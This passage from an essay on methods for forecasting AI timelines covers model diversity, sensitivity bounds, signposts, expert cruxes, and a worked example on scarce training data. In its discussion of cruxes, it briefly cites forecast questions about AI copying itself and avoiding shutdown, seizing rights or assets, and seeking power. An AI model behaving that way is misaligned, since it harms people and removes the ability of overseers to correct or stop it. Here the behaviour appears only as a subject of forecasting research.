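0.87 × √((1 + 27 × 0.6) / 28) ≈ 0.68

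Dudley and Eisenberg overstate how much independence would have reduced the models' combined error. They divide each model's relative error, 0.95, by the number of models, 28, and get 0.03. But averaging 28 independent models divides the variance of their errors by 28, and the typical size of the errors by √28, or about 5.3. The combined error would therefore have been 0.18, which is still a great improvement on 0.95.

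A model that fails for different reasons than the others can improve a combined forecast even if it is less accurate. Suppose each of the 28 models has an error variance of 1 and their average has a variance of 0.61. Now add one model whose errors are unrelated to theirs, and give it half the total weight. If it is as accurate as each of the others, the combined variance falls to 0.40. If its variance is 1.5, the combined variance still falls, to 0.53. If its variance is above about 1.84, adding it makes the forecast worse.

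For AI timelines, a model built around company revenue and customer demand, or around how laboratories and governments respond to incidents, might fail differently from one built around training compute. Forecasters would gain more from adding such models than from asking another team to choose new parameters for an existing one.

Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), in *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, simulated forecasters who could each consider only some of the factors that determined an outcome. The group predicted best when forecasters worked alone and earned more for being right when others were wrong. Letting them copy successful forecasters' models reduced diversity and made the group less accurate.

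For questions about dates after 2030, the tournament rewarded participants for predicting what other participants would say. This let the tournament pay people before anyone knew the outcome, but it gave them little reward for including a driver that everyone else had ignored.

In these simulations, the conditions that produced the most accurate groups also produced the least accurate individuals. An organisation that wants diverse forecasts therefore has to fund some models that will look poor on their own. It also has to spread its staff over several models, which leaves fewer people to find mistakes in each. Until outcomes are known, it can't easily tell a model that adds a new insight from one that is wrong.

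### Measuring independence

Forecasters can measure some of the overlap between models before they know any outcomes. Hong and colleagues count how often each driver appears across a group's models. If pᵢ is driver i's share of all these appearances, their index is:

diversity = 1 / (sum of pᵢ²)

Three models that all use only compute and algorithms score 2 on the index. If one uses compute and algorithms, another compute and research staff, and the third revenue and adoption, the score rises to 4.5. Forecasters could count data sources and the people who set the parameters in the same way. The index can't reveal a driver that nobody has included, and it counts a trivial driver as much as an important one.

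Another check is to change an assumption that several models share, for example by halving compute growth in all of them. If every model's forecast date moves by about the same amount, their agreement does not protect against a mistake in that assumption.

After enough questions have resolved, forecasters can calculate the correlations between models' errors and test how much the group's score falls when they remove each model. They also need to report each model's average error, because correlations don't measure constant bias. If two models both predict events five years too late on average, and their remaining errors are random and unrelated, their errors have a correlation of zero despite the shared five-year bias.

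Dudley and Eisenberg recommend recalculating correlations over time because they can change. That is practical for epidemic forecasts, which teams can score every week. Forecasters of AI timelines would have to compare errors on quantities they can check sooner, such as spending, revenue and test scores. Models that make different mistakes about next year's revenue could still make the same mistake about how much compute a transformative system needs.

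## How can a suspected variable be tested and watched before it matters?

Premortems, critics and diverse models all produce lists of suspected drivers. Forecasters can always add more to these lists, but they have the resources to measure only a few. For one milestone, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project listed AI's judgement in choosing experiments, problems with alignment, out-of-date inputs and "other unknown unknowns".

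### Choosing what to measure

A simple rule can rank the candidates:

priority = (p × Δ) / cost

Here p is the chance that the variable moves enough to matter, and Δ is how far the forecast would then shift. The table applies the rule to a milestone about three years away, using invented numbers.

| Candidate | Chance it moves | Shift if it does | Expected shift | Cost of watching it | Expected shift per week of work |
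| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data becomes too scarce to make use of more compute | 20% | 36 months | 7.2 months | 12 weeks | 0.6 months |
| Companies agree on a long pause | 15% | 24 months | 3.6 months | 2 weeks | 1.8 months |
| AI speeds up chip design | 10% | 6 months | 0.6 months | 8 weeks | 0.1 months |

The pause comes first because anyone can follow it in the news. Data comes second, although it has the largest expected effect.

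If the forecast serves a decision, Δ should measure how much the decision changes. For example, if a government would set up a testing agency now whether the milestone is three or six years away, knowing which is correct doesn't help it make that decision.

The rule is weak because p and Δ are guesses, often made by the people who missed the driver. The guesses are probably worst for politics. Nardo notes that the technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, held up, but the political and cultural ones mostly didn't. An analyst could therefore give candidate political variables a range for p and rank them by its upper end.

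Testing can also take much more effort than the table shows. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's assessment of Anthropic took a small team 11 weeks and interviews with about 15 employees, and that Anthropic had to agree to share internal records.

### How strong would the missing driver have to be?

Before measuring a suspected variable, an analyst can calculate whether it could matter. *Making Sense of Sensitivity* (Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett, 2020) gives a method for doing this when the conclusion is based on a regression, which is open to omitted-variable bias.

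The size of the bias depends on two shares. Let a be the share of the included driver's variation that the omitted driver explains, and b the share of the outcome's variation that it explains, in each case counting only variation that the rest of the model leaves over. Then:

bias = SE × √(df × a × b / (1 − a))

SE is the standard error of the estimated effect, and df is the number of observations minus the number of coefficients the analyst has estimated. To find what would wipe out the effect completely, set the bias equal to the estimate. If the omitted driver explains the same share r of both, this gives:

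r² / (1 − r) = t² / df

where t is the estimate divided by its standard error. Cinelli and Hazlett call this r the robustness value.

Their example is a survey of refugees from Darfur, in which people who had suffered direct physical harm scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of support for peace. With a t of about 4.2 and 783 degrees of freedom, r is 13.9%. That number is hard to interpret alone, so they compared the omitted driver with a known one, gender, which strongly affected people's views. An omitted driver as strong as gender would lower the estimate to 0.075, and one three times as strong would still leave 0.030. To overturn the result, a critic therefore has to propose a driver more than three times as strong as gender.

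AI data give much less protection. Suppose an analyst fits capability to training compute for 30 models and gets a t of 6 with 28 degrees of freedom. The robustness value is 66%, which looks very safe. But compute has grown so steadily that another steadily growing driver, such as research staff, might explain 90% of its variation. With a at 0.9, b needs to be only 14% to wipe out the estimated effect:

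36 = 28 × b × 0.9 / 0.1, so b ≈ 0.14

Bounding is most useful when the data include cases where the drivers varied separately, such as models of different sizes trained with the same recipe. It can't show whether a driver of the required strength exists.

### Assumptions and signposts

Many forecasts don't rest on a regression, and some of their weakest points are assumptions that nobody has written down. James Dewar and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army to deal with such assumptions. The method, which Dewar described in a 2002 book, has five steps that also work for a forecast.

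1. List the assumptions that the plan depends on, including the unwritten ones.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing, meaning that their failure would force a major change of plan, and vulnerable, meaning that they could plausibly fail while the plan is in use.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or measurements that would show an assumption failing.
4. Take shaping actions, which make the assumption less likely to fail.
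5. Take hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

The condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development, for example, is load-bearing, and OpenAI's short pauses in 2026 suggest that it is vulnerable. A signpost might be two leading companies stopping their largest training runs for three months. As a hedge, the forecaster could work out beforehand how much later each forecast date would be, and publish the new dates as soon as the signpost appears.

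A signpost needs a measurement that closely tracks the assumption. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that benchmarks may not reflect how much AI research work companies have automated. They propose separate metrics for the extent of automation and for its effects on progress and human oversight.

METR's assessment shows that such a signpost can be hard to interpret. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on an internal capability index, and about 29 a year since October 2025. That is a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Lorica adds that including models from other labs lowered the estimate to 1.4. If a forecaster had promised to revise the forecasting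 model at a speedup of 1.5, the choice of analysis would have determined whether that threshold was met. The forecaster therefore has to fix the method of calculation in advance, as well as the threshold.

Outsiders also couldn't check the whole result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers can compare the 1.9 with a published curve. They have to trust METR's judgement for the guess that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and that guess matters for the forecast. The speedup due to AI alone is roughly:

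1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

With a share of 50%, it would be 1.45.

### Questions that would change people's minds

For long-term risk, it is hard to find a near-term signpost that people with different views would accept. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for some with eleven experts concerned about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median time spent was 31 hours in the concerned group and 80 among the sceptics. The institute asked them for cruxes, which are questions that would resolve by about 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

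The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of them said the reason was the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release, so they were reacting to a change in the world and apparently not to the sceptics' arguments.

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%. The institute points out that a question with a much larger expected effect probably couldn't exist, because people who knew of one would already disagree less.

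A question can be worth watching even if it settles few arguments. At least half of each group had a crux that was 5% to 10% as informative as learning outright whether the catastrophe would happen. In one of the institute's examples, a participant starts at 25%, gives the crux event a 20% chance, and would move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. These numbers have to balance:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

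Forecasters can check their answers by comparing how they would change an estimate if an event happened and if it didn't. Someone who would lower the estimate if the event happened but wouldn't raise it if the event didn't happen has made a mistake somewhere.

In a second project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that person's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their estimates of extinction risk. These estimates were used to score each question's value as a percentage of the value of knowing whether AI will cause extinction by 2100, so a shocking event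 that almost certainly won't happen scores low.

| Question | Origin | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take important rights or assets from part of a population | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| A developer has to disable a costly AI that seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
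| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites | Forecasting sites | 0.28% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting sites. This is a fairly weak test, because the sites' users choose questions that interest them, and nobody had selected the popular questions for their bearing on extinction. The scores also come from only eight people's quick guesses about how they would react to events far outside their experience. McCaslin and colleagues hope to check, starting in 2030, whether forecasters change their minds as they predicted.

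The warning from the highest-scoring question would also come too late for many of the decisions it should inform, because AI would already have caused large-scale deaths. Analysts should favour signposts that leave time to act, even if they score lower. METR's capability tests leave more time, and both groups in the first project considered them relevant.

In the first project, near-term economic effects made weak cruxes, but in the second, revenue scored well with the superforecasters. With groups this small, the difference may be due to chance. The method is also expensive, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview and using language models for some of the work.

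### Allowing for what nobody has named

Signposts can't cover drivers that nobody has thought of. In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project started from the same model, each with their own parameter values, and allowed for the unknown in three different ways.

Kokotajlo moved the model's date for the Automated Coder only one month earlier. Eli Lifland kept a later median than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. Halstead thought the model was too confident, so he lowered its probability of an Automated Coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030 and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035.

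Halstead also adjusted the time from the Automated Coder to an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In a quarter of the simulations he set a minimum of six months, in case the model leaves out research steps that nobody can rush. To allow for AI speeding up chip production, he randomly assigned each simulation a maximum of two, five or ten years, or no maximum.

The team had good reason to expect omissions, because it had recently found that its model left out the time needed to retrain AI systems. When researchers discover a better algorithm, the company usually has to train an AI system with it before its AI becomes more capable. Adding this delay to the model made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely.

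These adjustments can be criticized as arbitrary, since Halstead's ten percentage points did not come from data. A forecaster who finds an early date embarrassing, or who wants to stay close to respected colleagues, can move it and call the change an allowance for unknowns. But making no adjustment is also a choice. It assumes that the model is complete, which the retraining error had just shown to be false.

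Writing the adjustment as a mixture makes it easier to criticise:

final probability = w × model's probability + (1 − w) × probability if the model is badly wrong

Halstead's numbers fit a w of 0.8, with an Automated Coder having a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and 40% by 2035 if the model is badly wrong. He didn't present his adjustment this way, and other combinations fit too, but this form lets a critic ask why a wrong model should mean only slower progress. If it were equally likely to mean faster progress, with a 90% chance by 2030, then the 2030 probability for a badly wrong model would be the average of 20% and 90%, or 55%, and the final figure would be 67% instead of 60%. Most of the adjustment therefore comes from the belief that unknown factors slow progress.

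Recent experience gives that belief little support. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated the pace. Lifland's experience at first seemed to support the belief. His group's earlier model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, his own adjusted median was 2030, and in August he thought 2030 looked more accurate. But by November he expected even a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so the unadjusted model may have been closer.

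The November update changed much more than the size of an adjustment. Lifland and colleagues now gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They tried several simple methods for estimating when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending the trend in the speedups that employees report gave mid-2028. They also reran their old model, keeping only the simulated futures in which AI had sped up progress about 1.7-fold by November 2026, and got a median of February 2027.

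Filtering the simulations like this is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but the August model had given such a speedup a probability below 4%, so the February date comes from a few unusual simulations of a model that had just failed. When Lifland and colleagues also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the dates moved later. They examined possible reasons for the model's error, including wrong parameters and faulty structure, but couldn't reach strong conclusions. They therefore didn't know whether they had neglected a variable or used a wrong number.

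Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. He thinks many people who revised their dates in November were making up for having ignored earlier evidence. Regular reviews should reduce this problem. The AI Futures Project had begun to hold them, but its April and August reviews did not prepare the group for November. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August review moved the median to November 2027.

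A low probability like that 4% can point to drivers nobody has named. Before each review, forecasters could publish their probabilities for the next quarter's measurements and agree to re-examine the model's structure if a result falls in the most surprising 5%. Some alarms would be false, since even a perfectly good model would produce at least one such surprise in ten independent measurements 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). Publishing the model's date next to the adjusted one would also let graders score the two separately and, over several years, see whether the adjustments help.

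### A worked case: running short of training data

Training data is a good candidate for the whole procedure because the August model assumes that gains from data keep pace with gains from algorithms. Lifland thinks modelling data separately would make timelines a bit longer, at least where developers can't rely fully on AI-generated data. The numbers below are illustrative.

The first step is to bound the variable's effect. Suppose that in December 2026 a milestone is three orders of magnitude of effective compute away, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, 0.6 from physical compute and 0.4 from algorithms. Patel and Han's small-scale experiments suggest that better text provides at least half of the algorithmic part, so we can use 0.2 as the contribution of data.

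If data stops improving and nothing else changes, growth falls to 0.8 and the milestone arrives after 3.75 years instead of three. Nine months is the most that this version of the problem can cost. But developers usually train larger models on more text. If they run out of good text, extra compute may also become less useful. If its contribution halves to 0.3, total growth is 0.5 and the milestone takes six years:

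3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 6

The three-year delay therefore depends mainly on whether a shortage of text reduces the benefit of extra compute. Counting the text left on the internet wouldn't show whether it does.

A better indicator is how much capability improves with each tenfold increase in training compute, measured between the two largest models in a family that were trained with the same recipe. If training text is running short, the largest model should improve less than expected from the trend in earlier families.

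The threshold could be that new model families from at least two developers each gain less than half as much from extra compute as the same developer's previous family did. One family isn't enough evidence. For example, Llama 3.1 benefited less from extra compute than Meta's two earlier families did, but Epoch AI distrusted that result.

The **date of review** is 30 June 2027, which gives developers six months to release new families. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the coming year, which includes the review date. That finding supports a low starting probability, though it comes from one company and is weaker evidence about the years after 2027. If the forecaster gives a 20% chance that text is about to limit compute, the average date is mid-2030.

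The forecaster also has to estimate how reliable the indicator is. Suppose it crosses the threshold 70% of the time if the problem is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. After a crossing, the chance that the problem is real becomes:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 64%

| Result on 30 June 2027 | Chance that text limits compute | Change to the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold crossed | 64% | Average date moves from mid-2030 to late 2031 |
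| Threshold not crossed | 8% | Average date moves to early 2030 |
| Too few new families to judge | 20% | No change; review again on 31 December 2027 |

The 10% false-alarm rate may be too low, because developers often distil small models from large ones, which makes the large ones look disappointing by comparison. At a false-alarm rate of 30%, a crossing would raise the probability only to 37%, and the average date would move to early 2031. The forecaster should therefore leave out families that use distillation, if developers disclose it.

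A crossing would also justify a more expensive test. A lab could train models of several sizes on a fixed collection of text, then repeat the runs with much more text of the same quality. If the added text restores the benefit of extra compute, the forecaster should give data its own term in the forecasting model. If it doesn't, the forecaster should lower the probability of a data bottleneck and look for a different missing variable to explain the slowdown.
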